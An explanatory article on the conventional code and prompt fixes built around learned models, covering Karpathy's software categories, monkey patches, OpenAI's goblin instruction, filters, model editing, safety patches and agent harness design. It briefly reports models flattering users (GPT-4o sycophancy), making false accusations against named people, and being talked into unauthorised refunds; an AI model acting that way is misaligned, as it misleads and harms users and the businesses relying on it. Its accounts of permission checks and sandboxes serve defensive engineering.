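# Hand-written code around learned models: scaffolding, "monkey patches" and the limits of verification

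## Hand-written code and learned models

Most AI products combine conventional code, which people write and can read, with a learned model, whose behaviour depends on numerical weights set during training. A driver-assistance system, for example, may use a model to detect lane markings in camera images, and code to pass the images to the model and send commands to the steering.

Hand-written code and learned models go wrong differently, and people repair them differently. When a model misbehaves, developers often leave its weights alone and add instructions, filters or checks around it. Some programmers compare this habit to a monkey patch, which means changing existing code while it runs without editing its source. The surrounding code and standing instructions make up the scaffolding, which many writers in 2026 call the harness. How much anyone can verify or guarantee about a product that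 combines code and a model depends first on what each of them is.

### Karpathy's three kinds of software

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and was later director of AI at Tesla, introduced the common terms in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. Software 1.0 is explicit instructions that a programmer writes in a language such as Python or C++. Software 2.0 is the weights of a neural network, which nobody writes by hand. Instead, people state a goal, such as reproducing a set of example answers or winning games of Go, and write the network's architecture, which is a rough skeleton. An optimisation procedure then searches for weights that meet the goal.

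A weight is a number that sets how strongly one quantity in the network affects the next. The smallest unit of a network takes some inputs, say x₁ and x₂, and computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where w₁ and w₂ are weights and b is a constant. Training sets the weights and the constant. The unit then applies a simple function to the sum, often one that turns negative values into zero, and passes the result on. A network has very many of these units, arranged in layers. Karpathy wrote of millions of weights in 2017, and large language models have billions.

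Training begins with roughly random weights. The computer runs the network on an example, measures the error of the output, and works backwards through the layers to find how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. A weight w becomes w − η·∂E/∂w, where E is the error and η, the step size, is a small number such as 0.01. If the error grows at a rate of 2 as the weight increases, the weight drops by 0.02. After many repetitions the network reproduces the examples well and, if training has gone well, handles similar new cases.

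Karpathy compared training a network to compiling, the step that turns a conventional program's source code into a file the machine can run. In Software 2.0, the dataset and the architecture are the source code, and the trained network is the compiled file. Developers therefore change the program by changing the data. When a network fails in rare or difficult cases, he wrote, they add more labelled examples of those cases and train it again, rather than writing code to fix the predictions.

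A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. In a model call, code sends the model text, called the prompt, and gets text back. During the call, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The serving software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. According to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a model on its own has no memory between calls. If a customer's second message refers to the first, code has to send the first one again.

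Prompts became the third category. In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk to students, Karpathy (2025) described prompts as programs written in English and called this way of programming Software 3.0. His example was sentiment classification, which means deciding whether a text is positive or negative. A programmer can write Python rules, train a network, or put a few worked examples into a prompt. He expected all three approaches to coexist, each with its own advantages, and advised newcomers to learn them all.

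A prompt shares features with both code and weights. People can read it and change it quickly, but its effect depends on the weights that process it. Fixing a mistake in a prompt means editing text and redeploying, while fixing one in what a model sees during training means retraining, as Hugging Face points out. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which he had a model draft and then checked, Karpathy (2026) gave the example of installing OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. A conventional installer would be a script with a branch for every kind of computer. OpenClaw's is a block of text that the user pastes into an agent, a system in which a model repeatedly chooses actions, code carries them out, and the results go back to the model. The agent inspects the machine and works around errors. The write-up calls this kind of program less precise but more adaptive.

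### How code and models differ

Code normally starts from a specification, a statement of correct behaviour precise enough to check an output against. The specification for a function that adds sales tax defines one right total for each price and rate. Nobody has a comparable specification for which arrangements of pixels show a cat, which is why people train networks on pictures of cats. In *Software 2.0*, Karpathy claimed that for a large portion of real-world problems, collecting examples of the desired behaviour is far easier than writing the program.

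Karpathy stated the condition more precisely in November 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced on his weblog. He wrote that training works extremely well where a system can start each attempt afresh, make many attempts efficiently, and have an automated process score every one. In his summary, traditional software automates what people can specify, and language models automate what people can verify. "Verify" here means scoring particular outputs, which is much weaker than showing that the model will be right on inputs nobody has tried. Even so, an article from the technical publisher O'Reilly warned that verification might prove harder than training the models.

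Changes also spread differently in hand-written code and learned models, although the difference is one of degree. If a programmer corrects the sales-tax function, the parts of the program that never use its result behave as before, and a text search will find the parts that do, except where a large program has hidden dependencies. In a neural network, many of the same weights contribute to very different outputs, so a round of training that corrects one kind of error can shift answers to unrelated questions. Editing a prompt doesn't change the weights, but the new sentence becomes part of the input to every later call and can alter replies on subjects it doesn't mention.

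Ordinary code gives the same output for the same input unless it uses the clock, outside data or deliberate randomness. Language models in normal use do not, and O'Reilly says that all interesting models produce different output if someone asks the question again. The variation comes mainly from the step that picks the next token. If the network gives "approve" a probability of 0.7 and "refuse" 0.3, and the software draws at random, about three calls in ten will end in a refusal. Developers can remove most of the variation between identical calls by having the software always take the most probable token, though a customer who words the same complaint slightly differently may still get a different answer. Networks are more regular than code in how much computation they use. Karpathy noted in 2017 that each pass through a typical network takes exactly the same amount, so a single pass almost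 never falls into an endless loop.

With code, a programmer can also find out why an output came out as it did by following the values from line to line to the condition that determined which branch the program took. In a network, every quantity feeds into many others. *Data ex machina*, Boykis's reply to Karpathy's essay, observes that tracing the steps of even a simple network can be daunting, and asks what developers would do when they could not understand why a network failed to tell a red traffic light from a green one. Karpathy had conceded much of this in his essay, which describes networks that work well although it is very hard to tell how, and says people will have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they do not. A language model will give a reason on request, but the same weights generate that reason, and it may not match the calculation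 that led to the answer.

### Tesla and the shrinking of hand-written code

Karpathy thought that in many fields the 99% model would replace hand-written code. His main example was Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In a talk that the news site Electrek reported on in 2018, he said he had pushed for more Software 2.0 in Autopilot during his eleven months at the company. He had come to worry less about algorithms and more about datasets, including how to label road lines that vary by region.

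Seven years later, Karpathy said that Autopilot had started with a lot of C++ code and some neural networks for recognising images. As the networks grew, the team moved functions into them and deleted the corresponding code. For example, the networks took over combining images from different cameras and successive moments into a single view of the surroundings.

Tesla went further after he left. According to the release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* (2024), a single network trained on millions of video clips replaced over 300,000 lines of explicit C++ for driving on city streets. The figure is Tesla's own, and it measures how much code the company removed, not how well the car drives. Electrek had heard from the internal test fleet that the new version was smoother in some situations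 and worse in others.

### The growth of code around language models

Products that run on language models contain very large amounts of hand-written code. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines roughly four million lines of source code from eleven agents, nearly all of them built for programming work. It defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything except the model. One of the eleven is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, whose source the company accidentally leaked in March 2026. The leak exposed around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, according to *Fortune* (Nolan, 2026).

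Much of the code in these totals draws the interface, stores sessions or connects plug-ins, and has nothing to do with correcting a model. Barbaste and colleagues also include a counter-example, Mini-SWE-Agent, which has a harness of about 100 lines. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software faults, its developers report scores in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. These results show that a model can repair software with very little code around it, and that line counts are a poor guide to how much support a model needs. They don't show that the extra code in larger systems is useless, because the scores are self-reported and come from different models and dates.

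The change in how developers respond to errors is better evidence of a turn. In 2017 Karpathy's remedy for a failing network was to add more labelled examples. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani (2026) instead advises developers of coding agents to engineer a solution to each mistake so that the agent never repeats it. They change the prompts, tools and checks and leave the model's weights as they are. Many developers have little choice, since they rent the model from another company and cannot retrain it freely. They also have good reason to expect these changes to work. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) states that the behaviour of an agent such as Claude Code depends on its tools, memory and execution loop as well as on the model.

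"Hand-written" has become a loose term. Karpathy reports that since December 2025 he has delegated large pieces of programming to agents and seldom needed to correct them. Code written by an agent still counts as Software 1.0 here, because people can read it and a computer executes it line by line.

Karpathy doubts that all this code will last. He had built MenuGen, an app that reads the dish names in a photograph of a restaurant menu and generates pictures of the dishes. It needed a web interface, payments and hosting. Then he saw someone get a similar result by giving the photograph to a Google model with one instruction. "A lot of this code shouldn't exist," he concluded. MenuGen is a favourable example for his view because a wrong picture of a soup does little harm, and the diner can see the dish when it arrives. Such errors are less acceptable in products that move money.

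### A refund assistant

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service assistant that reads complaints, works out whether a refund is due, and issues it. The shop's one firm rule is that a human employee must approve any refund above $200.

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived with a crack in its base. Code receives the message and fetches the order, one kettle at $48. It then assembles a prompt from the system prompt, the order record and the customer's message, with the system prompt first. The system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's input at every call, and here it contains the shop's refund policy. The model returns a category (damaged goods), a proposed refund of $48 and a draft reply. Code checks that the proposal is a number no greater than the price paid, compares it with $200, pays the customer and records the payment.

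| Task | Natural form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what the complaint is about | Model | Customers describe one fault in countless ways, but staff can easily label examples |
| Finding the order and the price paid | Code | The database holds one right answer |
| Judging whether the policy covers the case | Model, with the policy in its prompt | Words such as "damaged" and "late" need interpretation |
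| Capping the refund at the price paid | Code | It is a comparison of two numbers |
| Sending refunds above $200 to an employee | Code | The rule settles every possible amount |
| Drafting the reply | Model | Many different replies would be acceptable |
| Paying and keeping the record | Code | The payment must go out once, for the exact sum |

The approval rule takes four lines of code:

```
if refund > 200:
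    send_to_employee(order, refund)
else:
    pay(order, refund)
```

The code pays a refund of $200.00 and holds one of $200.01 every time, however the customer words the complaint. If the shop lowers the limit to $150, a programmer changes one number, and a manager who has never programmed can check that it is right. The shop could instead put the rule in the system prompt in English. A good model would probably follow it nearly always, but the shop would have to monitor the model to find out how often, and check again after each change of model or prompt.

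Writing the first task in the table as code would go badly for the opposite reason. A rule that searches for the word "broken" misses a customer who writes that the kettle "came in two pieces", and wrongly catches one who writes that her old kettle was broken and the new one is lovely. A programmer can add exceptions for years and still not cover everything customers write.

Code that a person can read may still be wrong. An agent wrote MenuGen's payment system to match purchases to user accounts by email address, and Karpathy had to step in because people often pay with one address and log in with another. The refund assistant needs a permanent customer number for the same reason. Once someone notices the problem, though, the fix is exact and will work for every order.

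Setting the size of a refund uses both forms. For a late delivery, the policy might allow "a fair part of the price", and the model judges whether that means $20 or $30, within limits set in code. The code checks the amount but not the judgement behind it. If the model mistakes a worn-out jacket for damaged goods and proposes $150, the code will issue the refund, because $150 is under the limit and nobody has defined damage in a form that code could check.

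## What "monkey patch" means, and how far it describes fixes to AI systems

If an online shop's assistant keeps refunding worn-out jackets, the shop could retrain the model, but it will more likely add a sentence to the system prompt or a check to the code. Some programmers call such a fix a monkey patch. The term has an exact meaning in conventional programming, and it fits some fixes to AI systems much better than others.

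### Monkey patches in Python and Ruby

A monkey patch changes a running program without editing its source files. Programmers mostly use monkey patches on libraries, which are ready-made code that other people maintain. In languages such as Python and Ruby, a running program can replace a function in a library with another one. The name seems to come from "guerrilla patch", meaning a change made by stealth, which became "gorilla patch" and then "monkey patch".

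Python's standard library has a function called `statistics.mean`, which calculates an average and stops with an error if the list of numbers is empty. Suppose the shop shows the average rating of each product, and the page crashes for new products that have no reviews. A programmer could stop the crashes like this:

```
import statistics

original_mean = statistics.mean

def mean_or_zero(values):
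    if len(values) == 0:
        return 0
    return original_mean(values)

statistics.mean = mean_or_zero
```

The code loads the library and saves a reference to the original function. It then defines a new function, which returns 0 for an empty list and otherwise calls the original. The last line replaces the original with the new function. The library's file on disk has not changed, so a programmer who opens it to see why a new product has a rating of 0 will not find the reason there. The patch disappears when the program stops, so the program has to apply it again each time it starts.

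The patch affects every part of the program that looks up `statistics.mean` from then on, including other libraries. If a weekly sales report relied on the error to catch missing data, it will now show an average of zero instead. The patch also has a bug. The original function accepts a stream of numbers arriving one at a time, but `len` does not work on a stream, so any code that passes one will now crash. A programmer thinking only of the ratings page could easily miss both problems.

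Many monkey patches also depend on a library's internal functions, which its maintainers never promised to keep. If a new release renames one, Python raises no error when the patch assigns a function to the old name, so the patch may silently stop working. A patch can also stay in place for years after the maintainers fix the original fault, because nothing prompts anyone to remove it.

Programmers use monkey patches for more than repair. Willison's *10 posts tagged “monkey-patching”* (2026), a collection that goes back to 2007, contains many examples from testing and tracing. In a test, a programmer can replace the function that charges a customer's card with one that returns a made-up receipt. In tracing, the replacement calls the original function and records its inputs and outputs. Attitudes vary between languages, and Willison wrote in 2008 that norms about monkey patching seemed to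 him one of the core differences between Ruby and Python programmers. According to a comment he quoted that year, Perl programmers treat such changes as a last resort because they tend to work when one person makes them and break when several people's changes mix.

### How people use the term in AI

Most documented uses of "monkey patch" in AI keep the literal sense. *Gödel Agent* (2024) describes an agent that improves itself by monkey patching. The agent inspects the variables of its own running Python program, decides whether its logic needs changing, and adds new code to itself in memory. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, also uses the term for this system.

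Some monitoring tools for language-model products, such as Langfuse, patch libraries in the ordinary way to record calls. A programmer's notes, *python wrapping* (2024), describe this as sensible for a monitoring library but advise others to think hard first. Someone who only wants to record their own calls can wrap them so that the monitoring is visible in the code. Patching becomes more attractive in a large codebase where major changes would be difficult or impossible.

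The Python library *Monkey Patch* replaces an empty function with a call to a language model while the program runs. The programmer writes the function's name, its types and a description of what it should do. The developers later renamed the library, and PyPI, the public index of Python packages, now lists it as *Tanuki*.

In all of these uses, the patch replaces conventional code. None of Willison's ten posts applies the term to a correction of a model's behaviour, which writers more often call a "patch" and companies tend to call a fix, a mitigation or a workaround. nilenso's *Weird system prompt artefacts* (2026), a blog post about the prompts of several coding agents, compares corrective lines in a system prompt to the small hacks that accumulate in a codebase. The comparison with monkey patches is therefore informal, and there is no agreed definition of which fixes to an AI system count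 as monkey patches.

*Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (2022) uses "patch" in a more technical sense, to mean a correction that developers write in ordinary language and store in a library. For each input, a trained component called the gating head scores every patch for relevance, and the system can apply only the most relevant one. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the library. The researchers also had to write templates in advance for the kinds of correction they anticipated, and they expected poor results on entirely new kinds, such as patches that require counting. A Python patch doesn't have this limitation, because the computer will evaluate any condition the programmer can write.

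### Prompt, code and weight patches

A fix to an AI system, such as one for the refund assistant's trouble with jackets, can go into the instructions, the surrounding code or the model itself.

| Kind of fix | What the developer changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt patch | The standing instructions | Add "Wear from normal use is not damage" to the system prompt |
| Code patch | The conventional code around the model | Send every refund on clothing older than 60 days to an employee |
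| Weight patch | The model's weights | Train the model further on complaints that staff have marked as wear or damage |

Prompt patches and code patches resemble monkey patches because they leave the faulty component as it is. They also have to be applied repeatedly, the prompt at every call and the code to every output. A weight patch changes the component itself, but it isn't quite like editing source code. In Karpathy's comparison of training to compiling, adjusting a finished model's weights without correcting the data is like editing the compiled file and leaving the source unchanged. The next model trained on the same data may have the same fault.

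### OpenAI's goblin instruction

In April 2026, readers of the published instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed a strange rule for the model GPT-5.5. The rule, quoted in Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, barred the model from talking about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. It appeared twice, and Gizmodo could not tell why it mattered so much. Gizmodo thought it unlikely that OpenAI had planted the words to detect attacks on the prompt. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, which Nick Pash, who works on Codex, denied.

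According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

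The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT offered users. Its system prompt described a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

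The Nerdy prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to train its models to adopt the personality. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. When OpenAI compared answers to the same task, it found that in 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for those without.

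The reward applied only to training under the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt as in answers with it. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop in which rewarded answers contained the words, the model produced them more often, and some of its answers were used in later training, which made the words more common still. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the habit, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

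OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained the creature words. But GPT-5.5's training had started before anyone found the cause. Employees who tested the model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added the instruction to the prompt as a stopgap. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option but still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had.

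The instruction resembles a monkey patch in most respects. OpenAI added it outside the model, leaving the fault in the weights, and it applied to every Codex session that used the standard instructions. People who found it without the explanation guessed at its purpose, much like the programmer who finds a rating of 0 and a library that looks fine. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without it, using a copy of the model's instructions with the lines that mention goblins deleted.

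Changing the rewards and the data was a repair at the source, in Karpathy's sense, so it could help only models that OpenAI trained afterwards. OpenAI says even that repair makes the creatures less likely to appear out of place. Its account gives no figures for how much the stopgap reduced them in Codex.

### The GPT-4o workaround and similar prompt fixes

A year earlier, OpenAI had used a prompt patch while it prepared to replace a model. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it praise almost anything users wrote, a behaviour developers call sycophancy. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI announced a first fix, saying that the company had launched the update with a system message that had unintended effects, and that it had found an antidote.

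*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) compares copies of the two prompts that someone had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one told it to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Anyone comparing the two would have concluded that the instruction to match the user's vibe had caused the trouble.

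OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase had not caused the flattery, according to an update on Willison's post, and other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. The new wording was a temporary workaround while OpenAI rolled back the updated model, so it had a planned end, which many monkey patches lack. A rollback restores the previous version, which removes the fault along with everything else that came with the update. The episode also shows that the content of a patch may reveal little about the fault, since a sentence against flattery can be useful whatever caused the flattery.

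xAI made a similar change to Grok 4. When users asked the model for its surname, it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what xAI or Elon Musk, the company's founder, had said on the subject. In a statement that Willison reproduced, xAI reported that it had "tweaked the prompts" and would continue to monitor the model. One added line told Grok that its responses must stem from independent analysis. It concerned the reasoning behind an answer, which is much harder to check than the presence of a forbidden word.

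A prompt patch can also fail while it is in place. Claude Code's prompt included an instruction to avoid excessive praise such as "You're absolutely right". According to nilenso, the praise continued anyway, and Anthropic seems to have removed the instruction, along with the rest of the section on tone, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. Nilenso attributes the later improvement to further training, though it presents its explanations of individual lines as conjectures.

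### Blocked labels and blocked names

Code patches come closer to the Python example, because conventional code can intercept an output every time. In a well-known case from 2015, Google Photos, which sorts pictures by what they show, labelled photographs of two Black people as gorillas. Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. When the magazine *Wired* tested the app in 2018, searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys still found nothing, even in collections with plenty of pictures of these animals.

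ChatGPT had a comparable block on certain people's names. In late 2024 users discovered that its replies broke off with an error message when they reached the name "David Mayer". A few other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had earlier made false accusations against both men. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and ChatGPT began to write it again. The company did not explain how the tool worked, but the interrupted replies suggested a separate check on the model's output.

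A filter on labels or names is built much like `mean_or_zero`. It lets the original component run and changes the result in certain cases, and it always works in those cases. It works less well as a repair because nobody can state the faulty cases exactly. The programmer knew that `statistics.mean` failed on empty lists and could test for them. Google would have needed a test for photographs of people that the model had mistaken for gorillas, and a program that could reliably recognise those would not have needed the filter. Google therefore blocked the whole category, and users could no longer find their pictures of real gorillas.

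The filter on names likewise blocked both too much and too little. It stopped harmless sentences about anyone called David Mayer, but a filter on "Brian Hood" would miss a false accusation that identified him as the mayor of his town without naming him. Blocking an output leaves the model unchanged. If a photo app is barred from using the label "gorilla", its model will still process a photograph of a Black person with the same weights, and may make a different mistake.

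### Fine-tuning and model editing

Developers who can change a model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. To fix the jacket problem, the shop could collect complaints about clothing, have staff label each one as wear or damage, and train the model on the results. The model might then handle worn-out shoes correctly too, which a rule about jackets would miss. But its judgements of late deliveries and missing parts might also change, so the shop would have to test those again.

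Model editing aims at a narrower change, often to a single fact. A method that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022 finds a layer of a language model that matters for recalling the fact and alters the weights there directly. The basic calculation is short. A layer takes a list of numbers k, which represents the subject, and multiplies it by a table of weights W to give the output Wk. Suppose the developer wants the output v instead. The simplest change that achieves this is:

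W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Here kᵀk is the sum of the squares of the numbers in k. With the new table, the input k gives exactly v. The output for a different input j also changes, by the full correction multiplied by kᵀj / (kᵀk), which measures how much j overlaps with k. An overlap of zero leaves the output for j unchanged, and an overlap of 0.5 moves it by half the full correction. The published method also accounts for which patterns are common in ordinary text, so that it disturbs them less.

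An edit like this is as exact as a monkey patch in its effect on k. But k is a pattern of numbers inside the network, and the same question worded differently may produce a slightly different pattern. The edit is also exact only for one layer's output, which goes through many more calculations before the model produces a word.

### Safety policy patching

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposed something closer to an ordinary software update, a small file that a company could send to its customers to make a released model safer until the next major version. The paper assumed that companies release major versions once or twice a year. OpenAI has since moved faster, going from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 in about half a year, but many organisations keep using older models after a new one appears.

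Their patch is best understood as a learned prompt that people cannot read. Before a language model processes a prompt, it turns each token into a long list of numbers. The patch consists of 50 such lists, whose values are learned in training and need not correspond to any words. The software places them in front of the lists for the user's prompt, and the model's own weights stay frozen. For Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with about seven billion weights, each list has 4,096 numbers, so the patch has 50 × 4,096 = 204,800, or about 0.003% of the size of the model.

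To train the patch, the researchers need a second model that already behaves more safely. They only need its answers, not its weights. In the first stage, they adjust the patch so that the original model becomes more likely to reproduce the safer model's answers token by token. In the second stage, they use pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the safer model's answer as the preferred one and the original model's as the rejected one. For each pair, they calculate

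r = log(p₁/p₀) − log(q₁/q₀)

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the preferred answer without and with the patch, and q₀ and q₁ are those of the rejected answer. Training reduces the quantity −log σ(0.1 × r), where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the patch has no effect, r is 0 and the quantity is 0.693. If the patch doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, r is 1.386 and the quantity falls to 0.626.

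The researchers discarded pairs in which the two answers were about equally safe, or in which even the preferred answer was unsafe. They needed both stages, because the first alone kept the text fluent but improved safety only modestly, while the second alone made the model safer but its text worse.

The researchers tested patches against toxic language, gender bias and compliance with harmful requests, on open models of roughly seven to thirteen billion weights. In each case, a plain instruction such as "Generate safe responses" helped only a little, while the learned patches made the models behave almost as safely as the safer models the patches imitated. To test harmful requests, the researchers gave each model 320 prompts from a standard test and had another model judge the replies. The patched models complied about as rarely as the safer models did. They also resisted about as well when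 attackers adapted their prompts to the model's responses.

Arif and colleagues compared the patch with LoRA on reducing toxicity. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that adds small trained tables of numbers to a model's layers. The patch cut toxicity in Llama-2-7B by 69%, and a LoRA adapter with 40 million numbers cut it by 73%. The researchers emphasise that the patch is about 200 times smaller than this adapter, but an adapter with 2.5 million numbers, only about twelve times the patch's size, also cut toxicity by 69%. The patch slowed the model by 2.5%, and either adapter slowed it by more than 20%.

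Combining patches worked badly. In a separate test on difficult prompts, the unpatched Llama-2-7B had a toxic rate of 100%, and the toxicity patch lowered it to 43%. The researchers then tried to add protection against gender bias:

| Method | Toxic rate |
|---|---|
| Toxicity patch alone | 43% |
| Average the numbers of the two patches | 100% |
| Train a second patch to work behind the first | 83% |
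| Train one patch on toxicity, then on bias | 58% |

The last two figures come from versions in which the researchers mixed toxicity examples into the bias training to help the patch retain what it had learned. The method that did best also reduced bias sharply. Even so, these results don't fit well with the abstract's description of the patches as "composable", meaning that users can combine them. Two learned prefixes act on the same model at the same time, and the second can undo much of the first's effect, whereas Python patches to unrelated functions normally don't affect each other.

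### Where the comparison breaks down

After Python runs `statistics.mean = mean_or_zero`, every later call through that name uses the new function. A prompt patch only makes some outputs more or less likely, without replacing anything. Suppose a model mentions goblins in one reply out of 100, and an instruction reduces this to one in 1,000. A million replies would still contain about 1,000 with goblins, and nobody can find the new rate by reading the instruction. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* makes the same point about regulation. It argues that a system prompt can reveal what developers intended, but certifying a model's safety requires evidence of what the model does, with new tests after each change to the prompt or to the setting in which people use it.

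Repeated patches also behave differently. If two programmers both assign a new function to `statistics.mean`, the later assignment takes effect and anyone can work out which it is, whereas two instructions in a prompt both remain and their combined effect is hard to predict. The programming tool Cursor, for example, tells a model to write "HIGH-VERBOSITY code", even if the user has asked for concise communication. nilenso guesses that a request for short answers had been making the code too short as well. Cursor also tells the model to call changes to code "edits" and not "patches". nilenso suspects that the model had picked up the word from the name of an editing tool elsewhere in the prompt. If these guesses are right, both lines correct the side effects of other instructions. Drew Breunig, who writes about prompts, told O’Reilly that teams build up "prompt debt" when they fight a model's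 training in this way.

OpenAI could have dealt with the goblins by adding a few lines of code that deleted the word from every reply. That would have worked every time, but it would also have deleted the word where it belonged, such as in a fantasy game someone was writing with Codex. The prompt instead allowed creatures where they were relevant and let the model decide when they were. In conventional code, a programmer can often write an exact rule with the right exceptions, as with the empty list of ratings, but OpenAI had no exact description of a relevant goblin to put into code.

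## What the code around a model does

Most scaffolding does things that a language model can't do itself, though some of it, such as OpenAI's instruction about goblins, exists to correct the model. A language model only produces text, so conventional code has to look up orders, pay customers and store earlier conversations. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 decisions that the builder of an agent has to make about this code. The list is based mainly on experience with one desktop agent.

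### One request through an agent

Suppose the online shop rebuilds its refund assistant as an agent, so the model can choose which records to look up before it proposes a refund. A customer writes that her $260 coffee machine came without its water tank and asks for her money back.

The code first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives in the next call. The context includes the system prompt, the customer's messages and a description of each tool. A tool is a function, such as `find_order` or `issue_refund`, that the code can run when the model outputs a call to it. If the code left out last week's messages, the model would have no record that the customer had already accepted a spare tank.

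The code can't include everything, because every model has a limit on the length of its input. According to *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of the program's source, Claude Code applies five methods of shortening the context in sequence before each model call. The methods that need less computation, such as cutting down an oversized tool result, come first. If the text is still too long, the model writes a summary of the conversation. If that summary omitted the spare tank, it would do the same damage as leaving out the message.

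The code then calls the model. The servers that host the model may be overloaded, or the connection may drop, so the code needs a time limit and a message to show the customer if the call fails. Otherwise she would be left looking at an empty screen.

The model outputs a request for `find_order`, receives the order, and then outputs a request for `issue_refund` with an amount of 260. These requests arrive as text, so the code has to parse them to work out which tool to call and turn the amount into a number. Joshi's list of failures includes a reply that breaks off in the middle of a tool request, which the program then runs anyway. If the refund request broke off after the digits "26" and the parser filled in the missing bracket, the customer would get $26 instead of $260.

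Before running a tool, the code checks permission. Joshi treats a model's reply as "a request, not a decision". Claude Code has rules that deny a request, refer it to the user or allow it. Deny rules override the others, and a request that matches no rule goes to the user. The shop could allow lookups and refunds of up to $200, refer larger refunds to an employee and deny any change to prices. Without such a check, anyone who talked the model into a $260 refund would receive it.

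Once an employee approves the refund, the code runs the tool, logging in to the payment service with the shop's credentials, which the model never sees. Some tools also need a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a program can use. If the customer attaches a receipt, for example, the program that opens it should run in a sandbox, because a malicious file could take control of that program. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out that permissions can fail while the sandbox works, and vice versa. The agent could refund the wrong order from inside a secure sandbox, and an approval rule would not contain a malicious program that had escaped from one.

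The code returns each tool result to the model with a label that identifies the request. If the model looks up two orders at once, the results may arrive in either sequence, and code that matched them by arrival time could assign a coffee machine's price to a kettle. Each request also needs exactly one result, even if it only reports that the lookup failed.

Retrying a refund could pay the customer twice, because the first attempt may have gone through even if the payment service didn't respond. The usual remedy is to give each refund a unique number and have the payment service ignore any request whose number it has already processed.

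Retries also need a limit. Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself* quotes a comment in Claude Code's source about automatic summaries of long conversations. In 1,279 sessions, the program had failed to produce a summary 50 or more times in a row, and in one of them 3,272 times. These failures wasted about 250,000 model calls a day until three lines of code set a maximum number of failures. Limits in separate layers of a program can multiply, so if three layers each make three attempts, one request can turn into 27.

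After the refund, the code stores information in two places, a memory and a log. The memory holds what the model may need later, such as a note that the customer still has to send the machine back. If she writes again on Friday, the code adds this note to the context so she doesn't have to explain everything again. The log records every model call, tool request, approval and payment for people to read. Without it, the shop could not tell whether an employee had approved the $260 or the permission check had failed. Joshi wants the code to record an action before running it, so that the log still shows the action if there is a crash halfway through.

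The code also has to decide when to stop. Claude Code normally stops when the model returns text without a tool request, but it can also stop at a maximum number of turns. Without a maximum, an agent could look up the same order repeatedly, and the shop would pay for every call. The code can also stop too early. A model may write "I'm issuing your refund now" next to a tool request, and if the code treated that sentence as a final answer, it would stop before issuing the refund.

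All of this is conventional code, and it is easy to get wrong. When Joshi checked the desktop agent against a 30-item list based on these decisions, it passed 11 items and failed 14. The other five were not tested.

### Permanent and compensating parts

We can sort the parts of an agent by asking whether the shop would still need each one if the model never made a mistake. A flawless model would always choose the right action from the information it had and write its request in the right format. But it would have no access to the shop's database or way to pay anyone on its own, and it would still have to deal with network failures and customers who lie.

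The parts of the code that deal with these facts are permanent. Only the other parts resemble monkey patches, because they compensate for the model's mistakes and a better model could make them unnecessary.

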